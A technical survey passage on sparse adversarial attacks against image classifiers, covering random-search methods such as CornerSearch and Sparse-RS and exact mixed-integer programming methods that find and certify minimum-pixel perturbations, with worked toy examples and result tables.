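so the first place has a probability of about 2%, the last 0.01%, and the top ten together 19%. For each ranking, it tests 1,000 random combinations of two changes, then 1,000 of three, and so on up to 50. CIFAR-10 has ten rankings, so each additional pixel costs up to 10,000 queries, and an image that resists throughout uses about 498,000. No combination depends on the result of another, so a graphics processor can test them in large batches.

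Against a Network in Network classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6% of images, changing a median of two pixels and taking 3.6 seconds per image. SparseFool changed a median of 12 pixels, and the Pointwise Attack, an earlier method that also uses only the network's outputs, changed three. On MNIST, CornerSearch succeeded on 97.4% of images with a median of seven pixels. CornerSearch scales badly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, its median was 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it took 953 seconds per image to SparseFool's 17 and failed on 6.7% of images.

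Ten repeated runs gave nearly the same success rates and identical medians, so the random draws matter little. However, all the runs draw from the same rankings, so their agreement does not show that the perturbations are minimal.

### Sparse-RS

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) drops the ranking and fixes the budget *k* in advance. The attack starts by giving *k* random pixels random extreme colours. In each round, it restores some of these pixels to their original colours and gives the same number of other pixels random extreme colours. It keeps the changes if the margin falls and otherwise undoes them.

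Suppose an attack on the six-pixel classifier can change at most two pixels, and the search starts with pixel 4 set to 0 and pixel 6 set to 1, which gives a margin of 1.06. Replacing pixel 6 with pixel 2, set to 1, lowers the margin to 0.06, so the search keeps the change. Replacing pixel 4 with pixel 1, set to 1, raises the margin to 1.3, so the search rejects it. Setting pixel 1 to 0 instead gives a margin of −0.7, so the attack succeeds after four queries, including the one for the starting set.

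The swaps become smaller over time. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, the attack swaps about eight pixels per round at first and one at the end. Croce and colleagues found that keeping the swaps small throughout also succeeds but needs more queries, while keeping them large succeeds less often. The table gives results on ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. In the averages, each failed attack is counted as using the full limit.

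| Attack | Network | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels, untargeted | VGG | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| 50 pixels, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| 150 pixels, untargeted | VGG | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| 150 pixels, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| 150 pixels, targeted | VGG | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| 150 pixels, targeted | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

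CornerSearch would use 401,408 queries on an ImageNet image before it combined any pixels. When it was allowed 600,000 queries and 50 pixels, the VGG network misclassified 82% of images, including those it got wrong before the attack. Sparse-RS raised this to 98.2% with a sixtieth of the queries, although Croce and colleagues ran CornerSearch on only 100 images because it required so much computation.

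Sparse-RS also showed that the robustness of ABS, an MNIST classifier, had been overestimated. ABS runs an optimisation for every prediction, so computing its gradients takes a great deal of computation. It misclassified 31% of the test images under earlier 12-pixel attacks and 55% under Sparse-RS.

Much of this speed comes from settling for a good set of pixels instead of the best one. Croce and colleagues prove a bound for a linear classifier with *d* inputs, each 0 or 1. If the search swaps one input at a time, the expected number of queries it needs to find *k* inputs that all rank among the best *m* is less than

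$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}.$$

An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values. With *k* = 150, the bound is below one query per value only if *m* is at least about 1,200, which is eight times the budget. Finding exactly the best 150 values by such swaps would take about 37 million queries on average. Measuring each value's effect separately would find them in about 150,000 queries, but only because the classifier is linear.

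### Fewer pixels or smaller changes

Sparse-RS always changes *k* pixels, and always by large amounts. The earlier *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) used differential evolution with a penalty on the size of the changes. Its attack changed five pixels by an average of 19 brightness levels per channel, whereas the one-pixel attack's changes averaged 123 to 145 levels on CIFAR-10.

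In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li treat attack success and perturbation size as separate objectives. Their method, SA-MOO, adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour channel of the chosen pixels, then clips the result to the valid range. Before clipping, the perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm equals the number of changed channels, so a smaller norm means fewer changed channels. A pixel drops out of the perturbation once the values added to all three of its channels are 0.

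The method keeps two candidates, exchanges pixels between them (crossover), and makes random swaps much like those of Sparse-RS (mutation). It compares candidates by three rules:

- An adversarial candidate beats one that is not adversarial.
- Between two adversarial candidates, the one with the smaller ℓ2 norm wins.
- Between two that are not adversarial, the one with the lower loss wins.

SA-MOO's order of priority between loss and size is essential. Under the conventional rule, which treats the two as equally important, targeted success on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 83.3% to 8.4%, presumably because small perturbations survived without fooling the network. Williams and Li found that removing crossover made no difference, so in practice SA-MOO is close to Sparse-RS with a different rule for which candidates to keep.

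SA-MOO was compared with a version of Sparse-RS that used the same rules and could also leave channels unchanged. With 1,000 queries and at most 24 pixels, SA-MOO fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 85.4% of images and changed 17.6 pixels on average, compared with 84.2% and 22.5 pixels for Sparse-RS. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 5,000 queries and at most 150 pixels, SA-MOO reached 97.6% with 131 pixels, and Sparse-RS reached 96.9% with 134. The published ℓ2 norms are harder to use because some averages exceed the maximum possible for the permitted number of pixels when values range from 0 to 1.

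### Later searches

Most later work aims to reduce queries or running time. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists attacks that rearrange an image's existing pixels, choose replacements by Bayesian search, or use reinforcement learning to learn where to search. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) describes a hybrid of gradient ascent and evolutionary search that ran 57 times as fast as differential evolution. *STROKE* (2026) searches over a few rectangles instead of scattered pixels, which makes the search space far smaller but covers only one kind of sparse change.

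*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses a method that moves a population of candidates towards a weighted average that favours the best ones. In dense targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the method took 494 queries on average, compared with 1,822 for an evolution strategy that estimates gradients. It is less suited to one-pixel attacks, because the loss has little structure to guide the population. The paper's convergence results apply to two related methods with infinitely many samples, and guarantee convergence only to a stationary point.

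### Colours between the extremes

CornerSearch, Sparse-RS and SA-MOO all move a channel to one end of its range or leave it alone. This loses nothing if the margin is a concave function of the changed values, because a concave function on a box is lowest at a corner. Linear classifiers satisfy the condition, but ReLU networks often do not. Two ReLUs are enough to make the margin depend on a grey pixel *v* as

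$$m(v) = 4\,|v - 0.5| - 0.5.$$

If the pixel starts at 0.9, the margin is 1.1. Changing the pixel to black or white raises the margin to 1.5, so a search that tries only those two values finds no adversarial example, even though every value from 0.375 to 0.625 fools the network.

It is unclear how often this happens on real images. On the ImageNet VGG network, Sparse-RS did better with extreme colours than projected gradient descent did with unrestricted ones (98.2% against 87.0% at 50 pixels), so choosing better pixels more than made up for the restriction. That comparison doesn't show how many images would fool the network only with intermediate colours. Adding a middle level to each channel would increase a one-pixel search on CIFAR-10 from 8,192 queries to 27,648, and the search could still miss a narrow interval.

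### Pixels that matter only together

CornerSearch's other shortcut is to judge each pixel alone. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) give some evidence on this from a small MNIST network. They ranked the pixels of one image by their weight in the network's output and used a constraint solver to look for attacks on every pair from the top 39. Of the 741 pairs, 93 worked, and in 55 of these neither pixel worked alone. The ranking was still useful, because for images of nine of the ten digits, the top four pixels contained a successful pair.

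This test could not reveal the worst failures of a ranking. It left out pairs with a pixel outside the top 39, and it allowed only changes that switched no ReLU on or off, so the effects of separate pixels added up.

When ReLUs can switch, two pixel changes may lower the margin only if made together. Suppose the margin is 1.2 and two black pixels *a* and *b* affect it only through the term −2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). Turning either pixel white on its own changes nothing, but turning both white lowers the margin to −0.8. A single-pixel ranking therefore scores both at zero. If 100 other changes each help slightly, CornerSearch never draws *a* or *b*, however many combinations it tests. Sparse-RS can find the pair, but only by luck, because neither pixel lowers the margin until the other is white. Greedy selection has the same weakness, as the next section shows with a three-pixel network.

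In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) test pixels one at a time and keep each change that lowers the loss. They guarantee that the search converges to a coordinate-wise optimum, an image that no single-pixel change can improve. In the example, the original image already meets that condition for *a* and *b*, although changing both would fool the network.

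## Finding the smallest perturbation with mixed-integer programming

Gradient and random searches can miss pixels that matter only together, and a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial perturbation exists. Mixed-integer programming solves both problems, but it takes so much computation that it works only on fairly small networks. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are all 0 or 1, with one for each pixel to record whether the attacker changes it and one for each ReLU to record whether it is on. The objective and constraints are linear, which makes this a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that general-purpose software, such as the commercial solver Gurobi, can handle.

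### Three pixels that mislead simpler searches

Take an image of three black pixels, *x* = (0, 0, 0), and a network whose margin is

$$m(x) = 0.5 - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.3\,x_3.$$

The ReLU is off at the original image, so the gradient is (0, 0, −0.3). A gradient attack turns pixel 3 white, lowering the margin to 0.2, then stalls because the gradient for the other two pixels is zero.

Greedy search, which adds the most useful single pixel at each step, also starts with pixel 3. After that, neither pixel 1 nor pixel 2 lowers the margin by itself. If the search adds one of them anyway, adding the other turns the ReLU on and lowers the margin to −0.8, but the perturbation now changes three pixels. Two are enough, because turning only pixels 1 and 2 white gives a margin of −0.5.

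### Writing a ReLU as linear inequalities

Call the ReLU's input *v* and its output *z*, so that *z* = max(0, *v*). Suppose that *v* cannot leave the range from *l* to *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* is positive. With a switch *a* that is 0 or 1, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le v - l\,(1-a).$$

If *a* = 0, then *z* ≤ *ua* and *z* ≥ 0 force the output to be 0, and *z* ≥ *v* restricts the input to 0 or less. If *a* = 1, the last inequality becomes *z* ≤ *v*. Together with *z* ≥ *v*, it forces the output to equal the input, and *z* ≥ 0 restricts the input to 0 or more. In each case the remaining inequality holds because *v* lies between *l* and *u*. Optimisation researchers call these big-M constraints, after the large constant *M* that often replaces −*l* and *u*.

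A ReLU whose input can never be negative copies that input, and one whose input can never be positive always returns 0, so neither needs a switch. Tjeng and colleagues encode max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, in a similar way, with one switch per value. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, as is batch normalisation after training.

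The method is exact only for networks made of such piecewise-linear parts, but many transformers use GELU, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. As Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, ReLU approximates GELU, but a proof about the approximation does not cover the original network.

### Counting the changed pixels

For a greyscale image, each pixel *i* has a switch *s*ᵢ and a change δᵢ that satisfies

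$$-s_i\,x_i \ \le\ \delta_i \ \le\ s_i\,(1 - x_i).$$

A pixel keeps its value if its switch is 0 and can take any value from 0 to 1 if the switch is 1. In a colour image, a pixel's three channels can change by different amounts but share one switch. Giving each channel its own switch would produce the entry-wise count instead.

The image must also fool the network. For a chosen wrong class *t*, this means *f*ₜ(*x* + δ) ≥ *f*ᵧ(*x* + δ), which is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. Another wrong class may score higher than *t*, but the correct class can at best tie for the highest score. To find the untargeted minimum, one can solve a program for each wrong class or a single program with extra switches that choose the class.

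The objective is to minimise the sum of the pixel switches *s*ᵢ, which counts the changed pixels. Minimising the ℓ1 norm instead requires no switches. Each pixel has a variable *t*ᵢ with *t*ᵢ ≥ δᵢ and *t*ᵢ ≥ −δᵢ, and minimising the sum of the *t*ᵢ makes each *t*ᵢ equal to |δᵢ|. This problem is easier to solve, and most of the published exact results for sparse perturbations are ℓ1 minima. On a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 minimum, rounded up, is a lower bound on the number of pixels that must change.

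### Solving the example by hand

All three pixels start at 0, so each δᵢ is simply the pixel's new value. The ReLU's input, δ₁ + δ₂ − 1, lies between −1 and 1. The whole program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ \ & s_1 + s_2 + s_3 \\
\text{such that}\ \ & 0 \le \delta_i \le s_i \quad (i = 1, 2, 3), \\
& z \ge 0, \quad z \ge \delta_1 + \delta_2 - 1, \quad z \le a, \quad z \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 - a, \\
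& z + 0.3\,\delta_3 \ge 0.5, \\
& s_1, s_2, s_3, a \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Solvers use branch and bound. They relax the program by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program they can solve quickly. The minimum of this linear program is a lower bound on the true minimum. If the relaxation does not solve the original program, the solver picks a switch, considers the cases 0 and 1 separately, and bounds each case in the same way. It discards any case that has no solution or whose bound rules out a smaller perturbation than the best found so far.

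In the relaxed program, adding *z* ≤ *a* to *z* ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ − *a* gives 2*z* ≤ δ₁ + δ₂. The requirement that the image fool the network then becomes

$$0.5 \ \le\ z + 0.3\,\delta_3 \ \le\ \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} + 0.3\,s_3 \ \le\ \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{2},$$

so the switches must add up to at least 1.0. The relaxed program reaches this value by setting *s*₁ = 1 and *a* = 0.5, which leaves the ReLU half on with an output of 0.5. The real ReLU would return 0 for that image. The bound of 1.0 therefore doesn't rule out a one-pixel attack, and the solver splits the problem on *a*.

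| Case | Lower bound on the pixel count |
|---|---|
| *a* between 0 and 1 (the root) | 1.0 |
| *a* = 0, ReLU off | no solution |
| *a* = 1, ReLU on | 1.5 |

With the ReLU off, *z* is 0 and pixel 3 would have to reach 1.67, which is impossible. With the ReLU on, *z* = δ₁ + δ₂ − 1, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ + 0.3*s*₃ must be at least 1.5. The number of changed pixels, *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃, must then also be at least 1.5, and since it is a whole number, it must be at least two. Changing pixels 1 and 2 fools the network, so two is the minimum. This also proves that no change to a single pixel, in any shade of grey, can fool it.

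### Amplitude caps and total variation

A cap of *c*ᵢ on the change to pixel *i* only tightens the limits the program already has:

$$-s_i \min(c_i, x_i) \ \le\ \delta_i \ \le\ s_i \min(c_i, 1 - x_i).$$

The caps may differ between pixels, so Croce and Hein's local-variation cap can be used without adding switches. Their colour version is linear in λᵢ, the shared factor that lightens or darkens pixel *i*. The constraint −κ*s*ᵢ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ*s*ᵢ links this factor to the switch *s*ᵢ.

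If no pixel in the example may change by more than 0.7, changing pixels 1 and 2 can reduce the margin by at most 1.4, to 0.1. Changing pixel 3 as well brings the margin to −0.11, so the minimum number of changed pixels rises to three. With a cap of 0.75 or more, the minimum stays at two, and with a cap below about 0.65, no attack exists.

Total variation can also be expressed with linear constraints. For each pair of neighbouring pixels *i* and *j*, the program needs one variable that is at least as large as the difference between their new values in either direction. A 28 × 28 image has 1,512 such pairs. To keep the pixel count as the first priority, one can solve the program twice. The first run finds the minimum count, and the second fixes that count and minimises the total variation of the altered image. If the three pixels in the example lie in a row, the second run replaces (1, 1, 0)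 with (0.75, 0.75, 0), which reduces the total variation from 1 to 0.75. The two grey pixels are also less conspicuous than white ones.

### Why an unfinished search still proves something

With the cap of 0.7, the relaxed program has a minimum of 2.45, so a solver can rule out every capped change to two pixels before it splits on any switch.

At any later point in the search, the true minimum is at least the lowest bound among the open cases or the size of the best perturbation found so far, whichever is smaller. Suppose a solver runs out of time with lower bounds of 3.2, 4.1 and 5.0 on its open cases, and its best attack changes seven pixels. Any successful attack must then change at least four pixels, so the solver has produced a certificate for three pixels and narrowed the minimum to between four and seven. An untargeted certificate uses the smallest such bound over all wrong classes.

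A solver can also minimise the margin within a fixed pixel budget. It can stop as soon as its lower bound on the margin is positive, which certifies the image, or it finds a perturbed image with a margin of zero or less. This is often quicker than finding the exact minimum, but stopping any earlier yields no certificate.

Such certificates depend on the solver's numerical tolerance. By default, Gurobi accepts a switch as whole if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number. If *u* is 1,000, a ReLU that should be off can then output 0.01. Tighter bounds *l* and *u* reduce this error and make the search much faster.

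### Tight limits on each neuron

Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that the strength of the relaxation is often a better guide to a program's difficulty than its number of variables or constraints. The three-pixel example shows how much this strength depends on *l* and *u*. If the solver knew only that the ReLU's input lay between −10 and 10, the relaxed program could set *a* = 0.05 and *z* = 0.5 without changing any pixel, so the first lower bound would be 0 instead of 1.0. In the version with the cap of 0.7, the cap lowers *u* from 1 to 0.4. A solver that kept *u* at 1 would get a first lower bound of 1.43 instead of 2.45.

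Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute the limits. It adds up the most and the least that each input can contribute to a neuron, but it ignores how those inputs depend on one another, so the limits become looser with every layer. Maximising and minimising each neuron's input over the relaxed network gives tighter limits but requires solving two linear programs per neuron. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons whose state it leaves undecided.

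They measured the effect of each technique on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, for dense changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and with a time limit of 20 minutes. The table gives average seconds per image.

| Version | Computing limits | Solving | Images unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.4 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.7 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Limits computed for all images, not just nearby ones | 1.5 | 56 | 0.47% |
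| One constant *M* in place of −*l* and *u* | 4,465 | 133 | 3.0% |

The 1.5 seconds in the third row exclude an hour spent once on limits that the solver could reuse for every image.

That row matters most for sparse attacks. A dense attacker who can shift each pixel by at most 0.1 stays close to the original image, where most ReLUs cannot change state. A sparse attacker can move any pixel from 0 to 1, so limits that ignore the budget have to cover every possible image.

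Using the budget tightens the limits on a neuron's input a great deal. Suppose a neuron has 784 black pixels as inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1, and its input for the original image is 1. That input can range from −38.2 to 40.2 if every pixel may change, but only from 0.8 to 1.2 if at most two may change. With two changes, the ReLU is therefore always on and needs no switch. Deng and colleagues compute these tighter limits by adding up only the *k* largest contributions.

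In the three-pixel example, such limits make branching unnecessary. An attacker who can change only one pixel cannot raise *x*₁ + *x*₂ above 1, so the ReLU stays off and the margin is at least 0.2. One practical approach is therefore to find a good attack first, then use the solver to check whether an attack with one fewer pixel exists.

The number of undecided ReLUs predicts the running time better than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to solve. The other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. The choice of solver also matters. On the easier network, the free solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 19 and 36 seconds, and GLPK failed to finish on almost 4% of the images.

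### Why no method is fast on every network

A short construction shows why finding the minimum pixel count is NP-hard. Suppose there is a list of jobs and a group of workers who can each do some of them, and the aim is to hire the fewest workers who can do all the jobs between them. This is the set-cover problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Give each worker a pixel that starts out black, and each job a ReLU, and let the margin be

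$$m(x) = \sum_{\text{jobs}} \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_{\text{workers who can do the job}} x_i\Big).$$

The margin reaches zero only when, for every job, the pixels of the workers who can do it add up to at least 1, so at least one of those pixels must have changed for each job. Turning the pixels of a complete team white brings the margin to zero. The smallest number of pixels that must change to fool this network therefore equals the size of the smallest complete team, and a method that could find this number quickly for every network would also solve every set-cover problem quickly.

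Minimising the ℓ1 norm gives a different answer here. Suppose there are three jobs, and worker A can do jobs 1 and 2, B can do 2 and 3, and C can do 1 and 3. Any two workers can do all three jobs, and turning their pixels white has an ℓ1 norm of 2. The attacker gets the smallest ℓ1 norm, 1.5, by turning all three workers' pixels mid-grey.

Because half-grey pixels can give a smaller ℓ1 distance, this construction doesn't prove that the ℓ1 version is hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use their own reduction from set cover to prove that even approximating the ℓ1 minimum is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln *n* of the true minimum on every network with *n* neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln *n* is about 9.

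These results concern worst-case networks, and trained ones may be easier. On small networks, fast lower bounds by Weng and colleagues were within a factor of two to three of the exact minima and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute.

### From tree ensembles to ReLU networks

Exact search for minimum perturbations began with a different kind of classifier, the tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares single input values with thresholds, so the ensemble's score jumps at the thresholds and is flat in between, and gradients can't guide the search. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) used a MILP solver to find the nearest input that such an ensemble classifies differently. On a digit-recognition task, small changes easily fooled both kinds of ensemble tested, boosted trees and random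 forests.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls the mixed-integer programming attack the strongest white-box attack on tree ensembles. Its variables stand for nodes of the trees, its constraints encode how the trees fit together, and its objective is the distance from the original input. Finding a single adversarial example can take up to an hour, which is too slow for adversarial training, so Kantchelian and colleagues trained with a faster approximate attack. This made evasion harder as measured by the number of changed inputs, but easier as measured by ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance.

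For neural networks, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to check whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. Reluplex is a verifier that combines linear programming with splitting on ReLUs when necessary. They started from an example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and repeatedly halved the range in which the minimum distance could lie, until it was narrower than 0.001. If the search is interrupted, the image is still certified up to the largest distance within which Reluplex has ruled out an adversarial example.

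Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons and was 97% accurate. For each measure, they ran 90 searches, one for each combination of ten images and nine wrong classes. On the ordinary network, 38 ℓ∞ searches finished, but only six ℓ1 searches did. On an adversarially trained version, 81 ℓ∞ searches and 64 ℓ1 searches finished. The adversarially trained network was probably easier to search because more of its ReLUs kept the same state near each image, a pattern that Tjeng and colleagues found in several kinds of robust network.

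The ℓ1 searches were slow partly because Carlini and colleagues encoded the absolute values with the identity |δ| = max(0, 2δ) − δ. This added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network that had only 72. The pairs of linear inequalities described earlier would have avoided the extra ReLUs.

Tjeng and colleagues published their MILP method later in 2017. On MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, it found exact ℓ∞ minima 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also found exact ℓ1 and ℓ2 minima. Other groups had already written ReLU networks as MILPs, but had paid less attention to the limits on neuron values.

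The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. Verification took 15 seconds per image on average and exceeded the time limit on only 0.31% of images. These tests allowed dense changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and fewer than 2% of the ReLUs were undecided. We can infer little from them about how large a network the method could handle if the attacker could change a few pixels completely.

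### Between big-M and the tightest relaxation

Big-M constraints give the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU based only on its total input *v*, but a relaxation that uses the separate inputs can be tighter. In the three-pixel example, the ReLU's output can never exceed *x*₁ or *x*₂, so a solver can add *z* ≤ *x*₁ and *z* ≤ *x*₂. This rules out the false solution in which pixel 1 alone turns the ReLU half on. But the first lower bound remains 1.0, because setting both pixels to 0.5 still satisfies every relaxed constraint.

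Together, all such inequalities describe the convex hull of the neuron, which is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each input separately. A neuron with 784 inputs can have 2⁷⁸⁴ such inequalities. One can replace them with an additional variable for each input of each neuron, but this makes the linear programs so large that the solver may run more slowly overall.

Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, divide each neuron's inputs into a few groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as one input. A single group is equivalent to big-M, and one group per input gives the convex hull. Grouping inputs with similar weights worked better than grouping them at random.

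They looked for the smallest ℓ1 change that would make an MNIST network prefer its second choice to the correct class. The table shows how many problems each version solved within an hour and, in brackets, its average time on the problems that all three versions solved.

| Hidden layers | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 neurons | 52 (11.3 min) | 93 (2.5 min) | 89 (2.8 min) |
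| 2 × 75 neurons | 16 (9.1 min) | 37 (5.2 min) | 31 (7.1 min) |
| 2 × 100 neurons | 7 (11.8 min) | 13 (9.5 min) | 10 (13.0 min) |

Two groups are clearly better than one, but the solver still fails on most images when the network's width is doubled. The average ℓ1 minimum falls from 6.5 on the smallest network to 2.7 on the largest. Larger networks may not be easier to fool, though, because the average includes only problems that every version solved, and those with small minima are probably the easiest to solve.

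A limit on the ℓ1 norm makes the problem more manageable. Tsay and colleagues also looked for the perturbation within a fixed ℓ1 budget that most favoured a chosen wrong class. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, big-M solved 92 of 100 problems with a budget of 2.5 and 38 with a budget of 5. Using two groups raised these numbers to 100 and 59.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to speed up these programs by changing either the formulation or the network. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the formulation. The model proposes versions of a program as computer code, a solver runs them on sample problems to measure their speed, and a second model uses the solver's statistics to suggest improvements. The best versions carry over to the next round, for five rounds in total. One test problem was to find the minimum targeted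 ℓ1 perturbation for a ReLU network.

On networks with layers of 40, 160 and 20 units, the new formulation cut Gurobi's typical time from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds. It solved 86 of 100 problems within ten minutes, compared with 71 for the standard version. The improvement over earlier methods is smaller than these figures suggest, because the standard version used one constant *M* for both sides of each ReLU. The new formulation uses separate bounds *l* and *u*, as Tjeng and colleagues had done in 2017. Its other main change is to represent each pixel's perturbation as an increase and a decrease.

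The experiments also support Tsay and colleagues' finding that the formulation with the tightest relaxation is not always the fastest to solve. For the travelling salesman problem, the formulation with the tightest known relaxation solved none of 100 hard cases within ten minutes, while a much smaller formulation with a weaker relaxation solved them all.

Removing some of the network's weights also makes the program easier to solve. Tjeng and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with one hidden layer. Setting 90% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero cut the average time from 312 to 22 seconds, while the test error rose from 4.2% to 4.9%. The certificates apply only to the simplified network, so its owner has to use it instead of the original.

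Pham and colleagues attack a network by setting its smallest weights to zero and using Gurobi to search the simplified network for adversarial examples within an ℓ1 budget of about 5. They test each candidate on the full network as it is found. They tried 160 problems on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, using networks with two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons and a limit of five minutes. Within that limit, the approach found better solutions than solving the mixed-integer program for the full network. Surprisingly, it worked best without the retraining that usually restores a simplified network's accuracy. The attack is heuristic because the solver's lower bounds hold only for the simplified network.

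Deng and colleagues use a MILP solver only for individual sets of *k* pixels that faster bounds cannot settle. Because the set is fixed, the program doesn't need binary variables to choose pixels, only to represent the undecided ReLUs.

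## Tree searches built for finding adversarial examples

A general solver such as Gurobi works through a list of inequalities without using the fact that they describe a neural network. A search written to find adversarial examples can compute its bounds faster, choose which cases to explore first, and start from the approximate solutions that gradient attacks produce within seconds. Ben Mhenni, Ibn Khedher and Canu (2024), in *Sparse and invisible adversarial attacks using MIP Optimization*, present such a search, designed to find a provably optimal perturbation that is sparse and hard to see.

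### The ℓ1 norm plus total variation

Their objective is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation plus a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In their abstract they do not specify whether the penalty applies to the altered image or to the perturbation alone. Their stated aim is to favour changes where the image already varies a lot. Only the altered image fits that aim, because the total variation of the perturbation alone doesn't depend on the picture underneath. Written out, the problem is then

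$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_1 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad m(x+\delta) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x+\delta \le 1,$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the network written as big-M constraints, the only binary variables are the ReLU switches.

As branch and bound fixes these switches one by one, it relaxes those still open, and a little algebra removes them altogether. For a ReLU with input *v* between *l* and *u* and output *z*, some relaxed switch satisfies the big-M inequalities exactly when

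$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}.$$

Each case in the tree is therefore a convex problem without binary variables. Ben Mhenni and colleagues formulate it with box constraints, which give each variable its own lower and upper limit, and solve it with an active-set method. This method holds some variables at fixed values, solves for the rest, and revises which variables are fixed until no change improves the solution.

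On the six-pixel classifier with the ℓ1 norm alone, for example, the method can start by holding every pixel at its original value. It then releases pixel 1 and, once that pixel is black, releases pixel 2 and reaches the ℓ1 minimum given earlier. In a sparse problem, most pixels never leave the list, which keeps the calculation small. The next case in the tree differs by only one switch, so the old list is a good starting point.

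Greedy search, here called greedy forward selection, sets the order in which the tree search explores cases. In the three-pixel network of the previous section, greedy search changed three pixels when two were enough. A tree search that begins the same way reaches the three-pixel answer first and can use it to discard cases that cannot lead to a better one. It then goes back to the cases in which pixel 3 stays black and finds the two-pixel answer, so a bad greedy choice slows the search but does not change its result.

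The approach comes from signal processing, where *Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Sparse Approximation in Signal Processing and Statistics* (Ben Mhenni, Bourguignon and Ninin, 2020) used branch and bound to approximate data with few nonzero coefficients.

For the adversarial version, Ben Mhenni and colleagues report that their search is more efficient than Gurobi and the state-of-the-art method. The networks and running times are not given in the abstract, so the size of the gain is unclear. *Robustness of Neural Networks Based on MIP Optimization* describes the same search without total variation and reports the same advantage over Gurobi and over MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. The comparisons with Gurobi and MIPVerify are not fully independent, since MIPVerify passes its programs to a general solver.

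### An optimal value and an invisible change

The search ends with a global optimum, so no other adversarial image has a lower value of the chosen objective at the chosen λ. Ben Mhenni and colleagues write that they can therefore "guarantee that the attack is both sparse and invisible", which is a broader claim than the one proved.

The three-pixel network shows how far this can be from sparsity. Its pixels lie in a row and all start out black, and its margin is 0.5 − max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) − 0.3*x*₃. Each perturbation in the table brings the margin to zero or below.

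| Perturbation | Pixels changed | ℓ1 norm | Total variation | Sum (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| (0.652, 0.652, 0.652) | 3 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

With λ = 1, the provable optimum is the last row, which changes every pixel in the image. It remains optimal for any λ above about 0.61. Below that, the third row is optimal. Minimising the ℓ1 norm can already change more pixels than necessary, and here the total variation term strengthens this effect because an even grey has no edges.

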